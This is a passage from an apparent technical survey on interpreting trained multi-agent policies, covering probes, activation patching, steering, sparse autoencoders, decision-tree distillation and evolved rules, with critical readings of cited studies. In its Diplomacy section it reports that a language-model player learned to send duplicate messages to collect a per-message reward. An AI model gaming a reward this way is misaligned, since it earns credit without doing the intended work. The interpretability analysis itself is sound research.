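The map improves on changing one input at a time because the program recalculates the whole observation for each point, which keeps the distances and directions consistent with each other. But the imaginary prey can still end up in situations that never arose in training, such as on top of a predator. The map also depends on the prey's heading, because to go east, a prey facing north has to turn right and one facing south has to turn left. An investigator should draw the map for several headings and mark the points where the observation is unlike any in the recordings.

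### Walls and target shapes

In a walled arena where an agent loses 0.1 points for touching a wall, the prey swirl in circles. To separate the effect of the walls from that of the predators, Mi and colleagues changed every prey's observations so that the nearest predator appeared exactly at the prey's own position. The prey kept circling and avoided the walls. The critic's estimates were also higher for the prey's real positions than for the nearest points on the wall.

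The false position is a problem because two solid agents can't occupy the same point. Also, when fewer predators are in view, the simulator fills the empty places in the list with zeros, so the network may have treated the false position as "no predator". The circling still suggests that the prey don't need to know a predator's direction to avoid walls, but they may not have behaved as they would with a predator close by. The critic's estimates are weaker evidence because the critic doesn't help choose the trained prey's actions.

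Mi and colleagues also used the map on robots that spread out to fill a target shape. Here they plotted only the critic's estimates. These were highest in the shape's empty centre at first, then near its edge once robots had filled the centre. The pattern was similar for a star and a letter B, even though the letter B test added noise to the robots' observations. This is less of a discovery than the herding result, because the reward already required robots to be inside the shape, avoid collisions and move towards empty areas.

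### Whether the prey respond to one another

If each prey just heads for the same boundary, the herd resembles the triangle formed by Grupen's pursuers, which ran towards the same target and ignored one another. The selfish herd hypothesis would then be wrong for these agents, because a prey that hides behind others has to respond to where the others are.

When the researchers removed the predators after training, the prey still faced the same way but no longer drew closer together. This suggests that the gathering depends on the predators and that the alignment has another cause. Li and colleagues had seen the same alignment and taken it as a sign of true swarming, since the prey had nothing to flee from. But the prey share one network, and each observes its own heading. They could all have learned to turn towards the same compass direction when no predator is near, without responding to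 one another.

Testing single prey would help separate these explanations. If a prey alone with the predators also settles on the boundary, the gathering doesn't require other prey. The investigator could also put one prey in an empty arena many times, with a different starting heading each time. If it always ends up facing the same way, the alignment doesn't require other prey either.

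## Reading the neural network inside each agent

Tests on inputs and actions show what an agent responds to, but not what its network computes in between. This limitation matters most for agents with memory, which can act on something they observed much earlier. A Capture the Flag agent that turns back towards its base may have remembered that an opponent took its flag, or it may turn back whenever it has been away for a while. To find out which, an investigator can examine the numbers the network computes between observation and action.

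### Facts that a probe can read

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that tests whether a network's internal activity contains a given fact. If $h$ is the list of numbers that part of the network produces at one moment, the probe's estimate of the probability that the fact is true is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training on recorded moments sets the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if two neurons have activity 0.9 and 0.2, their weights are 3 and −1, and the offset is −1, the sum is 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Investigators keep probes this simple so that a probe can't do much of the computation itself.

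Jaderberg and colleagues listed 200 yes-or-no facts about the game Capture the Flag, such as whether the agent was carrying a flag, and used probes to test how well each could be read from their agents' internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random moment when the fact is true than to one when it is false, so guessing would score 50%. The probe for "both flags are stray", meaning that neither flag was at its base, scored 91%, compared with 70% for agents trained by plain self-play. An agent usually can't see both flags at once, so it probably needs memory to know that both are stray.

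The researchers also ran the probes at different points in training. Knowledge of the agent's own base appeared first, followed by knowledge of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag, and later by knowledge of tagging and the teammate's situation. Early in training, the probes could detect that the agent's teammate was holding the flag only by combining the activity of many neurons. Eventually, one neuron became active only when the teammate was holding the flag.

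These results show what information the agents had, but not that it made them better players, because the stronger agents also had different internal rewards and reached different situations. The teammate neuron is an obvious candidate to explain escorting, but to test this an investigator would have to switch it off while the teammate carries the flag and see whether the agent still escorts.

### Why a readable fact may go unused

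*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in neural networks, mostly language networks. The survey warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what such findings justify. A fact can be readable from a network because it was already plain in the observation, because the network computed it for some other purpose, or because it happens to correlate with something the network does use.

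In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with memory to make soup with partners that varied in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The partners were already trained and did not learn further. The agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did, so it could do better by finding out what the partner was good at.

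Probes predicted the partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode they were no more accurate than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They were most accurate for the agent that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, and much less accurate for an agent that had met the same partners but could not influence what they did.

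However, the probes also became more accurate during the episode for that second agent and for a third that had trained with only one partner, though neither had much reason to track differences in speed. A partner that acts often changes the kitchen more often, and a network with memory will retain some trace of this whether or not it is useful. The gap in accuracy between the first agent and the other two is therefore more informative than the first agent's accuracy alone. The first agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, which is consistent with it using the information but doesn't prove that it did.

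### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a piece of internal activity affects what the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) sets out the procedure for language models, and it carries over directly to policies:

1. Run the network on an observation that produces the behaviour, and save its internal activity.
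2. Run it on a very similar observation that doesn't produce the behaviour.
3. Run the second observation again, but replace one piece of activity with the value saved from the first.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the first result, then repeat for other pieces.

Suppose a robot waits at a doorway with probability 0.9 when a teammate is in front of it and 0.1 when the way is clear. The investigator gives the network the input for the clear doorway, but sets one neuron to the activity it had when the teammate was there. If the probability of waiting rises to 0.7, copying that neuron's activity has restored (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75% of the difference between the two cases.

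*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that patching results depend on which two inputs the investigator compares and how they measure the output, and that patching shows a contribution under one set-up rather than the network's whole method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make definitive causal claims, which seems too strong. A patched-in value can also change the robot's behaviour just by disrupting the network. To check for this, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) repeats its patches with random values. If random values made the robot wait as often as the neuron's saved value did, the saved value would not explain the waiting.

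Testing every component of a large language model takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects first and check only the most promising ones exactly. These estimates are rarely necessary for small policies. The rod-carriers' network has 512 hidden units, so testing each one exactly takes 512 extra passes per observation.

Patching is also the usual starting point for finding a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a recognisable calculation. Once investigators know which components matter, they change only what one component passes to another to find which connections carry the effect. Finally, they replace the activity of everything outside the proposed circuit with values from other situations. If the robot still waits at the right times, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

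According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and work on agents has been limited to toy environments or static settings. An agent's inputs change as it acts, because each action affects what it observes next. A circuit that makes a robot wait at one step may have no role in what it does three steps later.

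### Steering a puzzle-solver

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes with interventions to investigate whether a single agent planned ahead. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had learned from rewards alone and had no built-in way to simulate the game.

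The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The network's three layers each keep 32 numbers for every square. A probe with 160 weights could read both facts from a single square's 32 numbers far better than a similar probe given the raw board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

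The probes' predictions, when the researchers drew them on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when the original route would not work. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps gave the network 15 more rounds of calculation, and the predictions became more accurate.

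Next came steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the network's activity to push its behaviour in a particular direction. The probes supplied the numbers, since each probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for every value $k$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the activity for the square at $(x, y)$. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of about the same size.

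| Route changed | Numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random results vary greatly from one random list to another and are surprisingly high, possibly because any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. This makes the first-layer result for boxes fairly weak evidence that the agent uses these facts to decide where to go, but the third-layer results are hard to explain otherwise.

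The same approach would suit a group. An investigator could train a probe to read, from a robot's network, where its teammate will go next, then add the probe's weights for "towards the door" to the network's activations while the teammate is standing still. If the robot moves out of the way, it acts on its prediction of the teammate. The main limitation would still be that probes can find only the facts that somebody thought to test.

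### Splitting activity into features

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of facts in advance. They address the problem that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, by splitting a network's activity into many features, few of them active at a time. If $h$ is the activity, the features $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ are

$$z = \max(0,\, W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W' z + b',$$

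and training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \beta \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each moment with as few of them as it can. A person or a language model then names each feature after looking at the moments when it is most active.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that had to sort shapes into four buckets. Each episode used one of two hidden rules, and the agent could learn which only from whether its moves were accepted or rejected. Its network produced 256 numbers at each decision, which the autoencoder split into more than 8,000 features. One feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded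 about half the time. It seems to mark the agent's first attempt to find out which rule applies.

The overall scores can mislead. For each bucket, Tan and colleagues picked out the features that were active mainly when the agent chose it. At least one of these was active in every decision to use that bucket, but the same would be true of a feature that was always active. When any of them was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time. Training had also rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the agent's choices, so some features should match them. Tan and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature changes the agent's move.

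### A Diplomacy player's changing habits

Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder differently in their study of language models trained to play Diplomacy. They had 6,400 transcripts from two training runs and used 900 from the more successful run for their main analysis. The player was a large Qwen3 model, but they used an existing autoencoder built for another model, Gemma 3. Its features therefore describe what the player wrote and can't show what the player's own network computed.

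The autoencoder had about 262,000 features. The researchers kept only the activity on the player's own words and looked for features that became more or less active during training. A language model described each of these features, rated how interesting it was, and then grouped similar ones. In a second approach, language models summarised every transcript, then every training step, and then suggested what had changed over the whole run.

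The summaries showed broad trends, such as more hostility to Germany and fewer errors in submitting orders, while the features showed habits of expression, including ultimatums and a fondness for royal titles and references to Napoleon, which increased sharply at step 13. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases, and the features also revealed that the player had begun to send duplicates. More surprisingly, it had begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain search for repeated text confirmed both habits.

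Yan and colleagues tested which descriptions helped language models tell early play from late play. Groups of features did best, followed by single features, of which 9 of 20 helped reliably, and then summaries. But one of the two samples in each test came from passages where the feature was active, so a judge who knew that references to Napoleon increase with training only had to look for those references. The test shows that the descriptions fit the text and that the direction of change is right, but not that they explain the player's strategy.

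People found the task harder. Of the 12 feature-based descriptions given to volunteers, seven raised accuracy and five lowered it, while only one of the six summary-based descriptions raised it. Each description received only about 15 answers, so the individual figures are rough.

Yan and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they put ten of the descriptions into the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 6 of 1,000 such comparisons. However, that p-value is consistent with 20 games for each set of instructions, and they describe ten. With ten games each, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value of about 0.06, so the gain is promising but not established. They also added all ten descriptions at once, so it is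 unclear which of them helped.

### How far to trust sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

Targeted probe perturbation is one way to test an autoencoder. For example, it switches off the features that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that probes for other professions still work. In one common version, repeating the measurement on the same autoencoder gave scores that varied by 23% of their average. When the test switched off many features, the score also fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

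The other is spurious correlation removal, which measures how much switching off certain features corrects a probe that has learned a false association. For example, if every doctor in the probe's training data was a man, the features switched off are those for gender. Chanin tried this measure on artificial data whose true features were known. An autoencoder built to match those features perfectly scored lower than 11 of 35 autoencoders trained on the data.

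The most reliable measure tests how well a few features can stand in for known facts across 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only 0.2% when the test was repeated, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar versions of the same design. Chanin also cites findings that only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, and that random features can match trained ones on several tests.

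All of this concerns language models, and small policy networks may behave differently. It would still be sensible to train several autoencoders on an agent's activity and keep only the features that recur across them. If the investigator already knows which fact to look for, a linear probe is simpler and often works better.

### Comparing the networks in a group

Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should apply all these methods to groups of trained agents. They suggest using sparse autoencoders to find agents with similar roles, interventions to work out what learned messages mean, and probes to follow each agent's knowledge through training. They also suggest steering swarms, for instance to make agents more cooperative or to divide collection sites among them. They call these directions speculative and ran no experiments.

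They say earlier work on groups had mainly used Shapley values, measures of how much policies differ, simplified copies of policies, and policies that predict named concepts. They proposed following knowledge with probes, which the Capture the Flag study had already done in 2018. The evidence for steering came from single agents. Their general case for studying finished policies is reasonable, but they say little about two problems that arise only in groups.

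The first is that activity in one network may not be comparable with activity in another. If all the agents run the same network, as the hide-and-seek agents and the herding prey did, an investigator can compare a neuron or feature directly between them. For example, they could check whether the feature for "teammate is building" is active in one hider while the other locks a ramp. If each agent has its own network, neuron 12 in one does not correspond to neuron 12 in another. Training a separate autoencoder on each network would not solve this, since two autoencoders may split even the same activity into different features. It is safer to choose a fact, train a probe for it in each network, and compare how accurately and how early the probes can detect it.

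*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) measures the mutual information between every pair of agents' internal activity, which doesn't require matching neurons. It then divides the agents into groups that share as little information as possible with each other. The experiments use small networks whose rewards depend on agreeing with others in their group, and two agents change groups halfway through, so the result can be compared with the known groups. When the groups are unknown, though, a shared cause, such as an opponent that two agents both watch, could distort this measure, as it did measures of coordination between moves.

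### Patching one agent while the others react

The second problem is that other agents respond to whatever the investigator does. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) addressed this problem in language models that had not trained together and played simple two-player games for ten rounds. Players changed their choice between rounds 64% of the time without messages, but only 19% of the time when they could exchange a sentence before each choice.

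To look for the cause, Lorè and colleagues compared a model's activity after messages that stressed mutual benefit with its activity after selfish ones. The difference gave them a direction $d$, scaled to length 1, which they removed from the activity $h$ at every choice:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d.$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 4). They then had the models play the whole game again, because changing one choice alters the history that both players respond to afterwards. Players switched more often in both models they tested. This shows that the direction affects the course of the game, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from a player's own change and how much from its partner's reaction.

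For agents in a simulator, three runs from the same saved state would separate the patch's direct effect from the partner's reaction to it. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the investigator patches one agent and replays its partner's recorded moves. In the third, the investigator patches the agent and lets the partner react. If a pair of cooks earned 80 points in the first run, 50 in the second and 70 in the third, the patch alone would have lowered the score by 30 points, and the partner's reaction would have recovered 20 of them. Someone who ran only the third version would badly underestimate what the patched activity does. The replay is only trustworthy for a short time, because the partner's old moves may soon make no sense, such as reaching for a dish that is no longer there. If the agents share a network, the patch must apply only to one agent's copy, not to the shared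 weights.

The effect of a patch can also depend on what the rest of the group is doing. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a language model answered 400 questions after receiving answers from four other agents, some of them wrong. Patching between layers 14 and 18 restored the model's confidence in the right answer by an amount that depended on how many of the other agents were wrong and how the prompt presented their answers. The patch made a large difference in one format once two of the four were wrong, but in the other only when they were nearly unanimous. If the experiment had used only the second format, with the other agents evenly split, those layers would have seemed to matter very little.

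## Obtaining rules that a person can read

Probes and patches produce separate findings about a network, such as which neuron tracks a teammate with the flag. A rule like "if a teammate is in the doorway, wait" is easier to use, because a person can apply it to a new situation without running the network. An investigator can get such rules by copying a trained network into a simpler form, or by inferring them from the group's recorded movements. An investigator can also search among readable rules from the start, but this produces new agents, which may not behave like the original ones.

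### Copying networks into decision trees

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on an agent's inputs, in which each answer leads to another test or to an action. Researchers call copying a network into a simpler model distillation. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, adapted a single-agent method called VIPER to groups. VIPER works in rounds:

1. The current tree controls the agent for some episodes while the program records the observations. In the first round, the network is in control.
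2. The program finds out which action the network would have taken at each observation.
3. It draws a training set from these examples, favouring situations where a bad action would be costly.
4. It trains a new tree on them.

After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best. The trees have to control the agent during training because their mistakes lead to situations that the network would never get into. The weight of an example is

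$$w(x) = V(x) - \min_a Q(x, a),$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected reward if the network acts in situation $x$, and $Q(x, a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ first. Suppose a robot at a doorway can expect 60 points from the best move and 10 from the worst, while on open floor it can expect 60 and 58. The weights are 50 and 2, so the doorway is 25 times as likely to enter the training set.

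The simplest version for groups, IVIPER, copies one agent at a time while its teammates keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to work with networks, although it will later have to work with other trees. For example, if two defenders have to cover two targets and each tree makes the same choice as its network in 90% of situations, a team of one tree and one network chooses correctly 90% of the time. This falls to 80% if both defenders run trees that err in different situations. With ten agents running trees whose errors are unrelated, it falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The problem is worst for small trees, since each has to leave more out.

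MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before extending a tree, it predicts for each example which agents' finished trees will choose correctly. If too few will, it drops the example, which reserves the trees' limited tests for situations where the team can succeed. Milani and colleagues allowed at most six levels, or 63 tests per tree, and found that MAVIPER's teams coordinated better than IVIPER's in three simple games. A possible drawback is that the trees are trained on few examples of making up for a teammate's mistakes.

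Training decision trees together is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) trains each tree separately but gives teammates the same examples, weighted by how much the whole team would lose from its worst combination of actions. This method matched the best earlier ones in much less time. If swapping partners has already shown that the agents don't depend on one another, copying each agent separately should be enough.

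A tree that earns a high reward may still be a poor explanation of the network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree that learned to land a simulated spacecraft did much better than the network it was copying, so the two must have behaved differently. Milani and colleagues judged their trees by performance because they planned to use them in place of the networks. A tree meant as an explanation should be judged mainly by how often it chooses the same action as the network in situations left out of the tree's training, which *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures. The investigator should also check that a team of trees still shows the group behaviour being studied.

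The choice of inputs matters too, because each test usually compares one input with a fixed number. A rod-carrier's tree that receives each robot's distance from the door needs many tests to approximate "I am nearer than my partner". One test is enough if the tree also receives the difference between the distances, but somebody has to think of including it.

### Inferring rules from a swarm's movements

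Sometimes the investigator cannot access the agents' networks, for example when studying animals or somebody else's robots. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) presents a method that uses only the swarm's movements and expresses the rules as a behaviour tree, which organises simple actions into a larger routine. Each tree runs three actions in sequence at every step, and all 20 simulated robots use the same tree. There are nine possible actions: approach neighbours, move away from them, avoid collisions, join the nearest robot, move at random, or head in one of four diagonal directions.

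The method looks for a tree that reproduces the observed movement. It starts with 50 random trees, simulates a swarm with each, and compares the result with the original swarm using eight measures. These include the swarm's central position, spread and density, and the distance between nearest neighbours. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines and alters the trees for 30 generations to minimise the difference.

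Alharthi and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated trees and recovered 75 exactly. To score the rest, they divided the number of parts two trees share by the number of different parts in the two trees combined. For example, if two trees have three actions each and share two, they contain four different actions, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The average overlap was 0.868. With four, five and six actions per tree, the method recovered 70, 57 and 43 out of 100 exactly.

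This was an easy test because the hidden trees used the same nine actions as the search and ran in the same simulator, so a correct answer always existed. The researchers also left out trees with actions that cancel each other, and they supplied simulated positions rather than real footage. Three actions allow only 165 combinations, or 729 if order matters, and the search can simulate up to 1,500 trees, so trying every combination would have taken less computation.

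The method missed random motion in 22 of the 37 trees that contained it, usually mistaking it for collision avoidance. Robots that are drawn together while avoiding collisions jostle about, which can look random. A recording of the whole swarm may not distinguish the two behaviours, but testing one robot in an empty arena would, because a robot with no neighbours has nothing to avoid.

The method returns the best match it finds, even if the trained neural network does not follow any combination of the nine actions. An investigator should therefore test the tree's predictions under new conditions, such as with half as many robots.

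### Evolving a tree and learning its actions

Crespi, Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, evolved decision trees as readable policies for a simulated battle between two teams of 12 on a grid. Evolution chooses the tests in each tree, and reinforcement learning chooses the actions at the leaves, where the branches end.

A genome is a list of 500 integers that a program converts into a tree of tests such as "enemy density to the right is below 0.2". The leaves start empty. The agent then plays 400 episodes, acting at random at first, and each leaf uses Q-learning to estimate the reward for each of 21 actions, as the rod-carriers' network did for its four moves. The agent earns 5 points for killing an opponent and 0.9 for hitting one, but nothing for cooperation itself. It loses 0.1 for attacking, 0.1 for dying and 0.005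 per step, so a successful hit that doesn't kill earns 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.795.

Each agent has its own population of 60 trees, and evolution runs for 40 generations. A tree's score is the 70th percentile of its episode rewards, which gives little weight to the early random episodes or to a few lucky ones. Successful trees can spread to the other agents' populations.

In ten runs, the final teams eliminated all their opponents in 81% of test episodes on average. Seven runs exceeded 90%, but one reached only 1%. When all 12 agents' trees had to use the same tests, though not the same actions, the average was 27%. The opponents moved and attacked at random, so these figures don't measure how well the trees would do against a competent team. The researchers also did not compare the trees with neural networks.

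In a follow-up, *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023) gave each group of agents a shared tree, which leaves fewer trees to read. These teams won completely in 75% of episodes. The paper also reports 51% for a single shared tree, but lists identical results with and without a handwritten starting tree, so one set is presumably a mistake.

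### One tree, read aloud

Both studies by Crespi and colleagues print the same tree, which has 13 tests. It can be rewritten as a list, in which the agent takes the action for the first condition that is true:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Enemy in the square below-left | Attack it |
| Teammate density in own area at least 0.5 | Move up-right if there are few teammates to the left, otherwise attack left |
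| Enemy directly below | Attack it |
| Enemy density nearby, below, at least 0.1 | Move down |
| Enemy above-left | Attack it |
| Obstacle above-left | Move down |
| Teammate density in own area at least 0.4 | Move down-right |
| Enemy directly above | Move right, or attack if an obstacle is above-right |
| Enemy density nearby, to the right, at least 0.2 | Move two squares right |
| Enemy directly to the right | Attack it |
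| Enemy density in the wider area to the right at least 0.5 | Move two squares right |
| None of these | Move up-left |

In plain English, this is roughly: "Keep moving up and left. Attack enemies in certain neighbouring squares, and move towards groups of enemies below or to the right. Back away from crowds of teammates. If an enemy is directly above, step aside unless something is in the way."

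The list also shows that the tree has no test for an enemy directly to the left, above-right or below-right, so the researchers are wrong to write that the agent attacks a square if an enemy is in it. The only "attack left" is in a leaf that the agent reached too rarely to learn a sensible action. Enemies to the left are not unusual, since the team starts on the right. Finding such a gap in a neural network would take many experiments.

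However, reading the rules did not settle what the agent was doing. In 2022, Crespi and colleagues described it as a "wing" that moves to the top left and intercepts enemies there. In 2023, they described the same tree as a "cavalry wing" that encircles the enemy and attacks from behind. The rules fit both accounts, but they contain nothing about encirclement, and opponents that act at random have no formation to get behind. Recordings could show how often the agent passes the enemy before turning back.

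After understanding one tree, a reader still has to read 11 more and then work out how the agents interact. Even for the one-bit robots, whose rules are much shorter, working out the interactions required a simulation.

### What language models have evolved

In several studies from 2026, a language model proposes the changes in an evolutionary search. The results are in code or plain English, but only some of them describe how agents behave.

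*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes learning algorithms evolved with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and automatic tests select the better ones. One of the algorithms learns games such as poker by playing repeatedly and favouring actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The researchers measured how much players could gain, on average, by switching to the best reply to the strategies it produced. This gain was smallest for the evolved algorithm in 15 of 18 games, compared with algorithms that people had designed.

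This algorithm fits in a short program, and reading it shows how the players learn. To find out how they play, such as when they bluff, a person would still have to study the strategy the algorithm produces, which can cover hundreds of thousands of situations.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written instructions for six language-model agents without changing the models themselves. The agents gathered materials for two building projects over 40 turns, and every ten turns the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The researchers scored each set of instructions, or "constitution", by

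$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the completed share of the projects, $V$ the share of agents alive at the end and $C$ the amount of conflict. Because four agents always had to go, the highest possible score was 0.6.

The best constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first is to deposit needed materials immediately. Others are to gather whatever the team lacks most, announce only rich finds, and not attack unless attacked. This constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for three general principles (be helpful, harmless and honest) and 0.332 for rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in one attempt. Messages and gifts made up 0.9% of actions under the evolved rules, compared with 62.2% under the general principles.

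These scores are hard to trust. The eliminations leave at most 180 individual turns (60 + 50 + 40 + 30), and an agent can gather only one unit per turn, but the reported 91% completion would take more than 250 units. The simulation must therefore have differed from its published description. The comparison with Claude was also uneven. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they printed omitted the score and gave the wrong carrying limit, one resource at a time.

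They attribute the improvement partly to less communication, which is plausible because each message used up a turn. But the rule about depositing could account for much of it, and removing only the limits on messages would help to separate the two effects. A written rule is just an instruction, so somebody has to check the recordings to see whether the agents follow it.

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved strategies directly as programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, each controlling three boats in a version of Capture the Flag. The search began with four handwritten strategies, and each new champion joined the opponents that later candidates faced. With the better of two language models, the final strategies won 68% of games overall and 61.7% against opponents not used in the search. The strongest competing method won 78% against familiar opponents but only 34.2%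 against unfamiliar ones. One evolved strategy came first in a competition with real boats and third in the simulated event.

Here the code does describe behaviour. In one champion, the available boat nearest its own flag becomes the defender at each step. Of the others, the one nearest the enemy flag becomes the main attacker. Grupen had to corrupt his agents' information to find out which one was defending, but here a person can read the rule in the code.

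### Readable code can still mislead

Much of a program may contribute little to its success. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs in which language models evolved code for mathematics and programming problems. None of the problems involved groups of agents, but the methods were similar to those used for the boats.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to improve its score. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues also tuned the numbers in 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs, using only 24 trials for each. Thirteen of the tuned programs equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of what the later versions added may therefore have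 been unnecessary.

The boats' evolved programs include new tactics, such as simulating 23 possible headings for the next 1.5 seconds before choosing one. A reader could easily credit the victories to this simulation even if they came from a better patrol distance. Li, Ge and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the search procedure, but not of removing individual tactics. The next step would be to tune the numbers in an earlier strategy, then delete the new tactics from the evolved programs one at a time and replay the games.

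Li, Schultz and colleagues ran such deletion tests on their game-learning algorithm. Removing the feature it was named after, which tracks how much its results fluctuate, hardly affected performance on new games. They then built a simpler, clearer version around three features: it ignores the first 500 of 1,000 rounds when averaging its strategy, quickly forgets that an action once did badly, and anticipates the next round. This version did worse on the four games used in the search, where it left players about six times as much to gain by switching strategy, but better on the other 14, where it left them about 24% less. The extra complexity had mostly fitted the algorithm to its training games. These results come from a single evolutionary run, and people had to decide which features to keep.

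### What clarity costs

Simplifying a policy can make it perform much worse. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as single-agent networks on most tasks, but much worse on two complex tasks, simulated running and walking. Larger trees might do better, but they are harder to read. The multi-agent trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 tests per agent when limited to 15 levels, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. Nobody could understand a whole team's trees at once, although each action depends on at most 15 or 20 tests. Such trees can explain a particular decision or let a computer check a policy, but they don't give a person an overview of the policy.

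Readable rules are sometimes a stronger option in practice than neural policies. Li, Ge and colleagues turned to evolving code because the neural policies they had trained for the competition could not beat handwritten strategies, though that may reflect how they trained those policies rather than what neural networks can do.

A decision tree that copies a network can match the network's actions in most steps and still miss the group behaviour it was meant to explain. Suppose a robot meets its partner at a doorway in only 2% of its steps and always waits, but drives forward the rest of the time. A tree with the single rule "drive forward" would agree with the network in 98% of steps but never wait for the partner. The investigator should therefore measure agreement separately for the steps in which the agents affect one another, and enlarge the tree until it is accurate there.

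## Checking how well people understand the result

A rule can match the agents' behaviour closely and still mislead its readers. They may apply it where it doesn't hold, or feel that they understand the agents when they can't predict what the agents will do. Investigators can detect these problems only by testing people.

### Summaries of tasks and teamwork

Boggess and colleagues explain teams in which each agent acts only on what it observes nearby. No agent has a plan for the whole team, so nobody can read the team's plan from one agent's network. The researchers therefore summarise which tasks the agents complete, which agents complete them and in what order, and leave out individual moves.

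Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle, robot 2 puts out a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together. Meanwhile, robot 3 checks some stairs. The program extracts each robot's sequence of tasks from its trajectory. It draws one node per task, labelled with the robots that did it, and adds an arrow from each task to the same robot's next task. The rescue is in the sequences of both robot 1 and robot 2, so arrows lead to it from the obstacle and the fire. The program then deletes any arrow that only repeats what a longer chain of arrows already shows. The result is a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw a partly known order.

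No chain of arrows connects the obstacle with the fire, or the stairs with any other task. The method assumes that the robots have no shared clock, so it treats the order of these tasks as unknown.

Diagrams from many simulated episodes also supply answers to three types of question:

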